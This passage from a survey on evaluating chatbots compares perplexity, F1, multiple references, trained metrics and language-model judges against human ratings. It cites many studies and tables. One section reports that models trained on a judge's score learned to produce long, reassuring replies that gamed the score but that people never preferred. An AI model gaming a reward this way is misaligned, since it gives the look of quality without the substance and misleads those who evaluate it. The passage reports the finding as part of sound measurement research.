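All four versions had much lower perplexity than the older model, but judges clearly preferred the older model to two of them. That perplexity comparison isn't quite fair, because Shum and colleagues measured perplexity on replies in which a blank had replaced each of the character's rarer words, and a blank is easier to predict. Comparing the four versions with each other is fairer. Changing how the model filled the blanks moved its perplexity by less than one point but more than doubled the share of judges who preferred it.

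Some researchers now report reply length alongside perplexity. In *YIELD*, De Lima and Yang (2026) train models to conduct interviews and measure perplexity on what real interviewers said, which they describe as a measure of conformity to human dialogue. They also report the length of the models' turns, because turn length varies a lot between language models and strongly affects how a conversation goes.

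### Do people prefer the replies that a model finds more probable?

Perplexity normally measures how well a model predicts a person's reply, but the same formula also works on a reply the model wrote. The average negative log-probability per token is then called the reply's surprisal. If a model's probabilities were a good guide to quality, people should rate its less surprising replies higher.

Shum and colleagues tested this on replies from their full model (most probable filling, with attention), which judges had rated from 1 to 5 on three qualities. Pearson's correlation between perplexity and the ratings was −0.015 for fluency, −0.190 for consistency with the earlier conversation and −0.147 for engagingness. All three are negative, as expected if lower perplexity means better replies, but they are weak. If each of the 100 replies counted once, the true correlation could plausibly be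 zero even for consistency.

Venkatraman, He and Reitter (2023), in *How do decoding algorithms distribute information in dialogue responses?*, had much more data. They generated replies with several kinds of decoding, using an existing version of the language model GPT-2 that had already been fine-tuned on PersonaChat. They collected four possible replies to each of 194 conversations, 776 in all, including some that people had written. Three raters judged whether each reply was related to the conversation, whether it encouraged the other person to continue, and whether it was interesting, answering "yes", "somewhat" or "no".

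Surprisal had a correlation of −0.13 with relatedness, −0.10 with encouraging the other person, and −0.01 with interest. The first two are statistically significant, but even the strongest accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the ratings, so the probability a model assigns to a reply barely predicts how people rate it.

These results compare individual replies and Meena's compare whole systems, so they don't contradict each other. Meena's perplexities are also measured on human-written replies, while the surprisal here is usually measured on a model's own reply. A model can improve on average as its perplexity falls even if its most probable replies aren't its best ones.

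A weak correlation could also hide a curved relationship. If five replies have surprisals of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and ratings of 1, 2, 3, 2 and 1, Pearson's correlation is exactly 0, although surprisal predicts the ratings perfectly. Venkatraman and colleagues mention earlier work that found lower quality at both extremes of surprisal, and Meena shows signs of this too. Picking the most probable of 20 sampled replies raised its SSA by about 10 points compared with using a single sample, but picking from 400 made its replies less sensible than picking from 20.

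Adiwardana and colleagues asked a version of Meena why it liked the ocean. Beam search, which looks for high-probability replies, produced "Why don't you like the ocean?" and several variations on "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." Random sampling produced replies about snorkelling, growing up in the desert, and the smell of the beach. The model gave these replies much lower probabilities, but they are clearly better conversation.

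Repetition can cause the same problem outside dialogue. *Simple Diffusion Language Models Are More Effective Few-Step Generators Than Reported* (2026) compares models that write a whole text in a few steps, using other language models to measure how predictable the texts are. In one setting, a model's texts had a perplexity 4.6 times lower than a competitor's, but judges didn't rate them any higher. The model often repeated chunks of sensible sentences, and repeated text is easy to predict.

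### Knowledge and enjoyment in Wizard of Wikipedia

On Wizard of Wikipedia's familiar topics, the model without access to Wikipedia had lower perplexity than the models that chose their own sentences from it. Dinan and colleagues also had people talk to these chatbots, so we can check whether the model with lower perplexity held better conversations.

Crowdworkers picked one of two or three topics, chatted with a chatbot for three to five turns, and rated from 1 to 5 how much they liked the conversation. Of the 546 conversations, 100 were between two people. The generative model with Wikipedia got significantly higher ratings than the one without it (p < 0.01).

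It isn't clear which perplexity to compare with these ratings, because Dinan and colleagues trained two versions of the grounded model and don't say which one people talked to. In one version, they sometimes hid the model's chosen sentence during training. They call the rated models their best, which suggests the version with hidden sentences, but the ratings table uses the name they give the other version elsewhere. The next table therefore lists both perplexities, with the hidden-sentence version second.

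| Generative model | Perplexity, familiar topics | Rating, familiar topics | Perplexity, new topics | Rating, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without Wikipedia | 41.8 | 2.11 | 87.0 | 2.54 |
| With Wikipedia | 54.8 or 46.5 | 2.92 | 88.5 or 84.8 | 2.93 |

On familiar topics, the model without Wikipedia had the lower perplexity whichever version people rated, and people liked it much less. On new topics, perplexity agrees with the ratings only if people talked to the hidden-sentence version. The ratings are also closer on new topics. If the 446 conversations with chatbots were spread evenly, each average comes from about 56, and the gap of 0.39 is only about one and a half standard errors. So only the familiar topics provide a clear case where the model with lower perplexity was rated worse.

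In this case, the model with Wikipedia had the higher F1 and people enjoyed it more, but its F1 lead of about one point didn't show how much more they enjoyed it.

The researchers also read a sample of the conversations and found faults that help explain the low ratings. The model without Wikipedia got stuck in loops, as in "cookies are made of flour, oil, oil, and oil". It gave nearly the same reply several turns in a row, and it claimed both to like and to dislike movies. Because of teacher forcing, perplexity can't detect any of this. The grounded model copied long stretches of Wikipedia and sometimes ignored its partner, and one conversation about dairy farming ended with facts about the iPhone.

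The retrieval chatbots' ratings on familiar topics were higher still, at 3.33 without Wikipedia and 3.43 with it. These two ratings did not differ significantly.

### Training a model to predict people

More recent work supports perplexity again. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model with three billion parameters, on DailyDialog in four ways. Two rewarded the model for giving the person's real reply a high probability. In one, the model learned to predict the reply directly. In the other, it first wrote out some reasoning, and the training favoured reasoning that made the real reply more probable.

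The other two methods rewarded the model using scores from a language-model judge. The judge scored how close the model's reply was in meaning to the real reply and how much of the real reply's information it included. One of the two resulting models also generated reasoning before its reply.

Two people then compared each model's replies with the real ones in 100 conversations, without knowing which was which. They chose the more natural and appropriate reply or called a tie. A model whose replies were as good as the real ones would win about half the time.

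| Model | Average log-probability of the real reply | Win rate against the real reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Trained to predict replies | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Trained to predict replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Trained on the judge's score | −4.4 | 0% |
| Trained on the judge's score, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

If these are natural logarithms per token, the perplexities range from about 3.5 for the best model to about 27,000 for the worst. The win rates follow the same order, apart from the tie at zero. The judge's scores rose steadily during training, but the models had only learned to write replies that scored well. Those replies were long and full of needless reassurance, and people never preferred them to the real replies.

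Two annotators judged only 100 replies, so the win rates have a margin of error of at least seven points either way. That is too wide to separate the two models that learned to predict replies, even though one had a clearly lower perplexity. Even the evidence that they beat the untrained model isn't overwhelming. The judge-trained models failed too completely for it to be luck, but anyone reading their replies would have noticed that without a score.

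The researchers wanted a model that says what a person would say, which is the goal that perplexity is best suited to measure, and they compared its replies with DailyDialog's own. A win rate of 50% means that people found the model's next line about as suitable as a line from a website for English learners. It doesn't show how the model would do over a whole conversation, or whether anyone would want to have one with it.

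### Sounding human and being good to talk to

Xu and colleagues describe perplexity and F1 as proxies for how human a chatbot seems, because a chatbot scores well on both by imitating people. But the chatbot that seems most human is not always the most engaging. Roller and colleagues trained one version of BlenderBot to avoid phrases that it overused. It beat Meena on humanness 70% of the time, more often than any other version, but on engagingness only 64% of the time, compared with 75% for the best version.

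Evaluators who read short conversations may also miss faults that would annoy a regular user. In 100 conversations, the best BlenderBot used the phrase "do you have" 110 times, while people used it six times in the same number of messages. That version still came within a point of matching human conversations on engagingness, but Roller and colleagues warned that it was nowhere near as good as this suggested.

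The gap between imitating people and talking to them well is wider for today's assistants. Companies usually take a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it further to follow instructions and be helpful. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* compared seven models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families before and after this training, using five collections of conversations. The instruction-trained versions had much higher perplexity on people's messages than on their own, while the base models had nearly equal perplexity on both.

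The researchers wanted to simulate users, so for them this was a reason to prefer base models. Someone choosing a chatbot by its perplexity on human replies would also pick the base model, even though companies do the extra training because it makes a better assistant. The researchers didn't ask people which version they would rather talk to. Even for simulating users, the best results came from having the base model write several possible messages and the instruction-trained model choose among them.

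## Does adding more reference replies repair the scores?

Unigram F1 penalises a good reply for differing from the one a person happened to give, so an obvious remedy is to collect several replies to the same context. Researchers usually compare the chatbot's reply y with every reference r in the set R and keep the best match:

$$\text{score}(y,R)=\max_{r\in R}F_1(y,r)$$

Some average over the references instead.

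### How much a few references can cover

If a context has N equally likely valid replies and we collect k different ones as references, a chatbot that picks a valid reply at random will match a reference exactly with probability k/N. With five valid replies, going from one reference to five raises this probability from 20% to 100%. With 500 valid replies, it goes from 0.2% to 1%. So extra references help most in turns that allow few replies, where a single reference was already a fairly good standard.

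F1 also gives credit for partial matches, so its gains are larger than k/N suggests. The next table uses the seven replies to "I love pizza" again. The references are drawn at random from what people say (the same reply can come up twice), and only the best match counts.

| What the model says | 1 reference | 3 references | 5 references | 10 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the seven replies, each as often as people say it | 0.21 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
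| Always "Pizza comes from Naples, you know." | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Always "You know pizza in Naples is pepperoni." | 0.34 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

With three references, the false sentence about pepperoni still scores higher than a model that talks just like people. With five, it scores lower. But the model that gives the same safe reply every time still scores higher than the humanlike model with ten references, because the most common reply is the most likely to match one of them.

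Averaging over more reference replies makes the scores less noisy but doesn't repair them. The expected average over several random references is the same as the expected score against one, so the three rows would stay at 0.21, 0.31 and 0.34 however many replies we collected.

### Five references for DailyDialog

Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019) tested adding reference replies to DailyDialog in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*. They cut the 1,000 test dialogues at every possible turn, which gave 6,740 contexts, and had a crowdworker write four different replies to each. Each context then had five references, including the original reply. In a check of 100 contexts, other workers rated 92% of the new replies appropriate or very appropriate, compared with 95% of the originals.

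The researchers then took 100 contexts and, for each one, collected a reply from each of four chatbots and from a person. Five workers rated each of the 500 replies for appropriateness, from 1 to 5. The table shows how well several automatic scores correlated with the ratings. Unigram F1 wasn't among them, but BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L are closely related to it. Vector extrema is a score based on word embeddings.

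| Score | Spearman, one reference | Spearman, five references | Pearson, one reference | Pearson, five references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-1 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| BLEU-2 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| METEOR | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Vector extrema | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

With five references, all eleven scores in the study correlated better with ratings, several starting from near zero. But a Pearson correlation of 0.29 accounts for only about 8% of the variation in ratings, so word overlap is still not a good measure of a single reply's quality.

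The improvement was clearer for whole systems. With one reference, three of the four chatbots beat people on BLEU-2. With five references, people scored 0.164 and the best chatbot scored 0.106. The top two chatbots also swapped places, so the one that raters preferred came first. But two of the embedding scores still ranked a simple neural network above people. The human replies in this comparison came from the new collection, so the same person probably wrote a reply and most of its references, which may have raised or lowered the human score.

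Extra references can raise the score of a good reply that shares few words with the original reference. For example, a customer asks for the bill, and a chatbot answers that it will grab it and be right back. Raters gave this reply full marks, but its BLEU-2 was 0.03 because the original reference was "ok, how was everything?". The score rose to 0.33 with the new references, which included "i'll be right back with it".

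The correlation with ratings rose sharply up to three to five references and levelled off at around eight. Gupta and colleagues concluded that four to eight replies cover the possibilities well enough, and suggested collecting more for more open-ended contexts. The levelling off could also mean that the remaining error comes from word matching itself, which more references can't fix.

### Measuring variety

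Several references also make it possible to test whether a chatbot can produce a range of good replies. The usual measures look only at the chatbot's own output. Distinct, for example, is the number of different words or word sequences divided by the total, and random words would score very well on it. Gupta and colleagues instead had each system produce several replies $y_i$ and measured how well they covered the M references:

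$$\text{recall}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\max_i d(y_i,r_j)$$

Here d is any similarity score, such as BLEU-2. Each reference gets the score of its closest match among the system's replies, so a system that says the same thing five times will match only one or two references well.

Three workers marked which of a system's five replies were appropriate, then rated how much those differed in meaning. Distinct, a metric computed on pairs of words, had a Spearman correlation of −0.13 with these ratings, and the correlation for recall with BLEU-2 was 0.21. Both correlations are weak, and the first is negative when it should be positive.

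### An easier test

*Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining* (Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced a larger set, for which annotators wrote five new replies to each of 19,071 DailyDialog contexts. The paper tested whether automatic scores could separate each valid reply from random lines from other conversations, using the other four valid replies as references.

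Guessing would be right half the time. Going from one reference to four raised BLEU-1's accuracy from 61.3% to 68.8% and ROUGE-L's from 59.5% to 68.3%. Both scores were still wrong almost a third of the time with four references, even though the researchers picked the best cut-off for each score. People find this task easy, since annotators who checked 500 of the random lines judged 95% of them irrelevant.

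Averaging over the references worked as well as taking the best match. This doesn't contradict the pizza example, because a random line from another conversation isn't designed to collect common words. Averaging removes noise, which was much of the problem here.

### Weighting references by quality

The references above all count equally, but some replies are better than others. Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) created a score called *ΔBLEU* that weights references by quality. For each test message from Twitter, they took up to 15 extra replies from similar exchanges in a pool of 29 million. Five crowdworkers rated how well each reply fitted its new context, and the researchers rescaled the ratings to weights between −1 and +1.

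In ΔBLEU, a matching word counts for as much as the best-rated reference that contains it. For a reply of m different words, with weights $w_j$ for the references $r_j$, the single-word precision is

$$p_1=\frac{\sum_{g}\max_{j:\,g\in r_j} w_j}{m\cdot\max_j w_j}$$

where g runs over the reply's words and a word found in no reference counts as zero. In one example from the paper, someone suggests playing in the rain. The best reference, with a weight of 0.9, begins "haha i love listening to thunder!" A poor one, "ohh i love that song", has a weight of −0.2. If a chatbot answers "i love that song", ordinary BLEU-1 finds every word in a reference and gives a precision of 1. In ΔBLEU, "i" and "love" count 0.9 each, but "that" and "song" occur only in the bad reference among the six printed in the paper. The precision is (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 − 0.2) / (4 × 0.9), or 0.39.

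To test the score, Galley and colleagues compared pairs of systems on blocks of 100 replies. They computed Spearman's correlation between the difference in automatic scores and the difference in human ratings:

| References used | BLEU | ΔBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Original reply only | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Those with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| All | 0.32 | 0.48 |

Adding the weaker references made BLEU slightly worse and ΔBLEU better. This test is closer to a real comparison between chatbots than a reply-by-reply correlation, and 0.48 is a clear improvement on 0.26. But a metric with a correlation of 0.48 would still often rank the wrong system higher when two systems are close in quality.

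ΔBLEU requires human ratings of every reference, though researchers can reuse the ratings. Its search also looked for exchanges in which both the message and the reply resembled the originals, so it was unlikely to find good replies on a different subject. The weights seem to need care too. Sai and colleagues tried a cruder version that gave valid replies a weight of +1 and random ones −1, and it separated good replies from random lines less well than ordinary BLEU-1 did (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.41).

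### Higher scores, same order

Extra references can change a chatbot's score a lot without changing its rank. Holl-E is a dataset of conversations that each draw on one document, and some of its test contexts have between two and 13 human replies. Kim and colleagues scored their model and its rivals against a single reference, and also against all the available ones, keeping the best score. For knowledge accuracy, they counted a choice as correct if it matched any sentence that people had used.

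| Model | F1, one → several | Perplexity, one → several | Knowledge accuracy, one → several |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' model | 29.8 → 36.5 | 48.9 → 28.5 | 29.2% → 39.2% |
| Strongest rival, which copies words from its sentence | 29.2 → 35.9 | 47.4 → 27.9 | 27.8% → 37.8% |
| Same rival without copying | 27.8 → 33.7 | 119.9 → 66.7 | 27.6% → 37.3% |
| BERT-based model | 25.9 → 31.1 | 112.6 → 66.9 | 28.2% → 37.5% |
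| Original Wizard of Wikipedia model | 20.1 → 24.3 | 140.6 → 83.6 | 22.7% → 32.3% |

Every trained model's F1 rose by between 20% and just over 25%, and every perplexity fell by about 40%. The F1 ranking didn't change. On perplexity and knowledge accuracy, only models that were nearly tied swapped places.

Collecting more replies would not have changed the conclusion for anyone who ranked these models with a single reference. But the scores are not reliable measures of quality, since a model didn't get better when its F1 rose from 29.8 to 36.5. The two rankings may also agree because they share the same bias. The researchers collected human ratings on Wizard of Wikipedia but not on Holl-E, so the Holl-E ranking can't be checked against human judgment. Most of the models were also closely related, and the order did change in Gupta and colleagues' study, which compared more varied systems and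 included a human speaker.

Taking the best score is a particularly bad idea for perplexity. Suppose we use all seven pizza replies as references and keep each model's lowest loss. The model that gives the Naples reply 94% of its probability now has a loss of 0.09 bits, and the model with exactly the right probabilities, which won under ordinary log loss, has 2.32 bits. So choosing the best reference removes perplexity's guarantee that no model can beat the true probabilities on average. Averaging the loss over the references would keep that guarantee.

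### Several usable facts

More references can also help with knowledge selection, where a chatbot may choose a different fact from the one a person chose. In *Multi-Sentence Knowledge Selection in Open-Domain Dialogue*, Eric, Chartier and colleagues (2022) re-examined Wizard of Wikipedia to identify which sentences the wizard could reasonably have used.

In a pilot, 40 annotators read 20 dialogues, each with about 30 candidate sentences, and marked every sentence that could support the next reply. On average, 77% of them marked the wizard's sentence, but everyone marked it in only one of the 20 dialogues. This fits Kim and colleagues' finding that people rarely guess which sentence the wizard used, since most people agree that the wizard's choice was fine but few would have made it themselves.

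The full dataset, WOW++, covers one turn from each of 798 dialogues. Ten crowdworkers judged each candidate sentence, which counted as usable if at least six of them chose it. On average, eight sentences per turn were usable. 41 turns had exactly one usable sentence, and 39 had none. In 160 of the 697 dialogues where the wizard's sentence was among the candidates, fewer than six workers chose it. In one of these, a speaker mentions having had a broken heart, and the wizard had picked a plot summary of a television comedy.

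The figure of eight depends on the cut-off, which Eric and colleagues set at the third quartile of the votes. About a quarter of the 30 candidates therefore had to pass, however the annotators voted. The more solid finding is that in most turns, six or more people out of ten agreed on several sentences.

They then trained a language model, RoBERTa, to rank the candidates. The table shows how often its first choice was a usable sentence. TF-IDF matches words without any training on the task and gives more weight to rare words.

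| Ranker | New topics | Familiar topics |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 66% | 74% |
| RoBERTa, trained on 400 contexts with all usable sentences | 75% | 84% |
| RoBERTa, same 400 contexts with only the wizard's sentence | 30% | 45% |
| RoBERTa, trained on the full original dataset | 65% | 71% |

The 400 contexts with several answers were more useful for training than the full dataset of about 120,000 examples with one answer each. The ranker in the third row probably did badly because its training treated many usable sentences as wrong. However, the test used the same rules for correct choices as the WOW++ training data, which favours the ranker in the second row.

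The human tests don't show that people notice the benefit of training on several answers, because none of them compared the WOW++ ranker with the one trained on the original dataset. In one test, two experts rated replies from 0 to 2 after GPT-2, a language model, was given either the wizard's sentence or the one with the most votes. On new topics, the sentence with the most votes made replies more informative (1.25 against 1.00) but about as appropriate (1.34 against 1.33). In another test, annotators judged replies based on RoBERTa's choices more appropriate than those based on TF-IDF's in 49.5% of comparisons, and less appropriate in 21.5%.

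### Who writes the references

Human-written references are expensive. Gupta and colleagues needed almost 27,000 new replies for one test set, and Eric and colleagues warned that their annotation would be costly to scale up.

How the reference replies are collected also affects which chatbot replies score well. Gupta and colleagues compared four replies from one worker with one reply from each of four workers. The four workers' replies were more alike, with an average overlap (BLEU-1) of 0.44 against 0.38, because a single writer can avoid repeating themselves. Replies from different workers therefore better represent what people usually say, but cover a narrower range. Sai and colleagues told their annotators to write at least eight to ten words and to avoid stock phrases such as "Okay". This makes a generic reply less likely to match a reference, but it also penalises a chatbot for answering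 briefly when a short answer is best.

Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used language models to write the extra references. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had GPT-3.5 reword each reference in ten ways. On Chinese-to-English translation, this raised BLEU's rank correlation with human judgments from 0.145 to 0.194, and it also helped on summaries and image captions. But rewording only adds other ways to say the same thing, so ten versions of "Pizza comes from Naples" don't help the score of a chatbot that mentions Hawaiian pizza instead.

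Reference replies for dialogue need to differ in content. For *DRE*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write five valid replies and five misleading ones for contexts from PersonaChat and another chat dataset, at a cost of about $1,000. Annotators found more than 98% of a sample of 1,200 appropriate. The researchers used the replies to train and test a system that judges chatbots, and kept GPT-4 from rating its own work. They also had native speakers revise the test replies to sound more human.

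Word overlap has a similar problem even without a judge. If GPT-4 writes the references, a chatbot that resembles GPT-4 will share more words with them, whether or not people prefer it. Lee and colleagues used five models to get more variety, but models from different companies tend to give similar replies, so their references may vary much less than those of five independent writers.

Extra references may also help less with today's chatbots than the older experiments suggest. *References Matter* (2025), which studied summaries rather than dialogue, found that the scores' agreement with human ratings rose steadily with more references when older systems wrote the summaries. Agreement was generally lower for summaries by large language models. The dialogue experiments tested weak systems, and some of their replies were plainly irrelevant. Such systems are easier to tell apart than two fluent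 chatbots that both give sensible answers.

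## Can trained metrics or language-model judges stand in for people?

A chatbot can always give a good reply that isn't among the reference replies, however many researchers collect. Reference-free metrics avoid this problem by checking whether a reply suits the conversation before it. Researchers first trained small networks to do this, but now they mostly use large language models.

### Scoring a reply against its context

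Many trained metrics are networks that learn to tell real pairs of context and reply from random ones. Researchers pair half of the contexts in a dataset with the replies that actually followed them, and the other half with random lines from other conversations. The network's score for a new reply is its estimate of the probability that the pair is real.

Let p(r|c) again be the probability that a person gives reply r in context c, and let p(r) be the share of all replies, across all conversations, that are r. The best possible network would give the score

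$$\frac{p(r\mid c)}{p(r\mid c)+p(r)}$$

Suppose each of the seven replies to "I love pizza" makes up one in a million replies overall. Then "Pizza comes from Naples, you know", which 20% of people say in this context, scores almost exactly 1, and so does the reply about Hawaiian pizza, which 12% of people give. The score doesn't depend on which of the seven somebody recorded. If people say "I don't know" equally often in every context, it scores 0.5, so dull replies also get lower scores in this game.

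The formula is undefined for a reply that nobody gives in any conversation, such as "You know pizza in Naples is pepperoni". A real network scores such a reply based on similar sentences, and would probably score this one highly because it is about pizza. Training on random lines mostly teaches a network to detect replies that belong to a different conversation, and does little to teach it to detect replies that are false or contradict an earlier turn.

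### What USR learned to detect

Mehri and Eskenazi (2020), in *USR*, combined this game with a measure of fluency. They started from RoBERTa, a language model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides of it, and built the metric in four steps:

1. They trained RoBERTa further on Topical-Chat, a dataset of conversations about interesting facts, so that it learned how people write there.
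2. To score a reply, a program hides one word at a time and records the probability RoBERTa gives to the real word. The sum of the log-probabilities measures whether the reply is understandable and natural.
3. They then trained RoBERTa on the matching game. One version sees the conversation and the fact that the speaker was given, and measures whether a reply fits the context and is interesting. Another sees only the fact, and measures whether the reply uses it.
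4. A regression turns the scores for these five qualities into one overall score.

The name stands for "unsupervised and reference-free", but the regression learned its weights from people's ratings. Only the parts are unsupervised.

To test the metric, six dialogue researchers rated 360 replies from Topical-Chat and 300 from PersonaChat, with three raters for each reply. The table shows Spearman correlations with their ratings of overall quality. The last row is the average correlation between two raters.

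| Score | Topical-Chat | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram F1 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| METEOR | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| USR | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Another rater | 0.72 | 0.66 |

USR's scores correlated with human ratings much more strongly than F1 did, but much less strongly than a second person's ratings did. On PersonaChat, the correlation was 0.53 with ratings of how well a reply fitted the context, and 0.02 with ratings of how interesting it was. That fits USR's training, since learning to match replies to contexts mostly teaches relevance.

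USR also ranked whole systems in the same order as people on both datasets, but this is less impressive than it sounds. The five systems on Topical-Chat were a person writing new replies and one Transformer with four decoding settings. The person averaged 4.80 out of 5, and the four settings averaged 2.76, 2.40, 2.39 and 2.29. Putting the person first is easy, and the human ratings can't establish an order between two settings only 0.01 apart.

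Mehri and Eskenazi recommended the USR metric for choosing settings during development but said researchers should not use it to claim that one method beats another. They also warned that it might misjudge retrieval chatbots and models too similar to the networks inside the metric.

### Twenty-three metrics on ten datasets

By 2021 developers had proposed many such metrics but had tested most of them on different data. Yeh, Eskenazi and Mehri (2021), in *A Comprehensive Assessment of Dialog Evaluation Metrics*, tested 23 metrics against ten sets of human ratings. They left out perplexity because they had no access to the models that generated the replies.

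The next table gives the best Spearman correlation on each set, alongside USR's. The correlations are for single replies, except in the last row, where they are for whole conversations. The name in brackets is the project or competition that collected the ratings.

| Conversations | Rated samples | Best metric | USR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical-Chat (USR) | 300 | USR, 0.42 | 0.42 |
| PersonaChat (USR) | 240 | USL-H, 0.52 | 0.42 |
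| ConvAI2 (GRADE) | 600 | GRADE, 0.57 | 0.50 |
| DailyDialog (GRADE) | 300 | DEB, 0.36 | 0.06 |
| EmpatheticDialogues (GRADE) | 300 | DEB, 0.40 | 0.26 |
| DailyDialog (HolisticEval) | 200 | HolisticEval, 0.76 | 0.65 |
| DailyDialog (PredictiveEngage) | 600 | USL-H, 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Twitter (DSTC6) | 40,000 | BERTScore, 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Chats with Meena and Mitsuku (FED) | 500 | DynaEval, 0.32 | 0.12 |
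| Chats with 20 newer systems (DSTC9) | 2,200 | FlowScore, 0.14 | 0.02 |

USR, GRADE and HolisticEval each came first on ratings that their developers had collected, and Yeh and colleagues found that most metrics did best on the data their developers had first used. One reason is that the metrics' networks had trained on similar conversations. Developers may also have adjusted a metric's design until it worked on their own ratings. However, DEB, which Sai and colleagues trained on their dataset of several valid replies per context, came first on two datasets that others had collected.

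USR's correlation was about 0.65 on two of the three DailyDialog rows and 0.06 on the third. The replies in the two sets with higher correlations came from older, simpler networks, and one of those sets also included human replies. Stronger systems wrote the replies in the third set. The questions also differed, since HolisticEval's raters judged only whether a reply was coherent with its context. A metric validated on weak chatbots may therefore not work as well on good ones, even when the conversations come from the same source.

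USR's perfect ranking of systems did not hold on other datasets either. Its correlation with people's ranking was 0.15 for the 11 systems in DSTC6 and 0.13 for the 20 in DSTC9. FlowScore, which models how information develops over a conversation, had a correlation of 0.14 for single conversations but 0.90 for the 20 DSTC9 systems, so averaging can make a noisy metric useful. GRADE, the best metric on the ConvAI2 replies, had a correlation of −0.48 on the same 20 systems, meaning it tended to rank worse systems higher. Human ratings were needed to tell which of these two metrics to trust.

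### Good replies that don't resemble the reference

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogues in Latent Space*, tested metrics on 600 replies that had little word overlap with the reference. Three people rated each reply for appropriateness and coherence, and about two-thirds were good despite the low overlap. In one example, someone is excited about going camping, and the reference says it's too cold. The chatbot says that camping sounds fun and that it likes the beach. People rated its reply 4.5 out of 5.

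| Metric | DailyDialog | PersonaChat |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| BERTScore | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| RUBER | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| MAUDE | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| MDD-Eval | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| CMN, the paper's own metric | 0.62 | 0.27 |

These are Spearman correlations. MAUDE and MDD-Eval score a reply against its context, while RUBER uses the context and the reference. On DailyDialog, RUBER and MAUDE did worse than plain word overlap, even though the test set contained only replies unlike the reference. MAUDE was trained on PersonaChat and did better there.

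CMN still uses a reference. It adds together two measures, how closely the reply relates to the reference and how closely it relates to the context, and gives the second more weight when the reply looks like a plausible next line. When Zhao and colleagues used only the plausibility part, which comes from the matching game, the correlation was 0.59 on DailyDialog and 0.14 on PersonaChat. Scoring against the context removes the penalty for saying something new, but these networks were uneven at identifying good replies.

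### Asking a language model

Researchers now usually replace the trained network with a large language model and written instructions. There are two main kinds of prompt:

- A **rating prompt** contains the conversation, the reply and a description of each point on a scale, and asks for a number. For example, King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, used a three-point scale for the naturalness of coding assistants. The top score meant clear and concise communication, and the lowest meant communication that a user might find frustrating.
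- A **pairwise prompt** contains the conversation and two replies, or two whole conversations, and asks which is better. It usually allows a tie.

Ratings are convenient for comparing many systems, because 12 systems need only 12 scores per context, while comparing every pair takes 66 judgments. But judges often give nearly every fluent reply a 4 or a 5, so ratings may miss differences that direct comparisons would reveal.

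With a language-model judge, researchers specify the qualities to score through instructions, rather than through training data as with USR. A researcher who cares about empathy can ask the judge to rate it, but the judge may not be able to recognise it.

### From no agreement to strong agreement

In *StoryMI* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), six language models wrote simulated sessions of motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a client's own reasons to change. Two experts with backgrounds in clinical psychology rated 120 sessions, 20 from each model, from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The language-model judges, GPT-5-Nano and GLM-5, used the same scales. The table gives Pearson correlations between the judges' and the experts' ratings.

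| Quality | GPT-5-Nano | GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress towards a resolution | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Depth | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Adherence to the counselling method | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Coherence | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Naturalness | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Empathy | 0.01 | 0.03 |

With 120 sessions, a measured correlation of 0.01 means the true correlation could plausibly be as high as about 0.19, which would still be weak. Disagreement between the experts doesn't fully explain the judges' poor results, because the experts agreed most on adherence, where both judges did badly. The empathy result may be due to almost every session getting a 5, which would leave little variation to correlate. GPT-5-Nano gave its own sessions an average of 4.90 for empathy, and the experts' averages for two other models were 4.97 and 4.95.

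By contrast, *MultiTalk* (2026), a benchmark for speech models in long conversations with several people, found that two language-model judges agreed closely with people on the final score. It compared the judges' scores with human scores on 100 samples, 20 from each of five models. The Spearman correlation with human final scores was 0.90 for Gemma-4-31B and 0.85 for Qwen3.5-27B. On the three groups of qualities behind the final score, Gemma's correlations ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 and Qwen's from 0.73 to 0.77.

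This test was probably easier because some of the models were so bad. The five averaged between 2.5 and 13.2 out of 100 on the benchmark, where the human participants scored 68.7, and two scored below 0.4 on the Chinese conversations. A judge that could only tell sensible replies from nonsense would agree with people much of the time. The models that produced the therapy sessions, by contrast, all write fluently.

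King and Flanigan had human ratings for 360 conversations between coding assistants and a simulated user, 30 from each of 12 systems. They reported a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemma 4 31B's agreement with the human ratings was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence.

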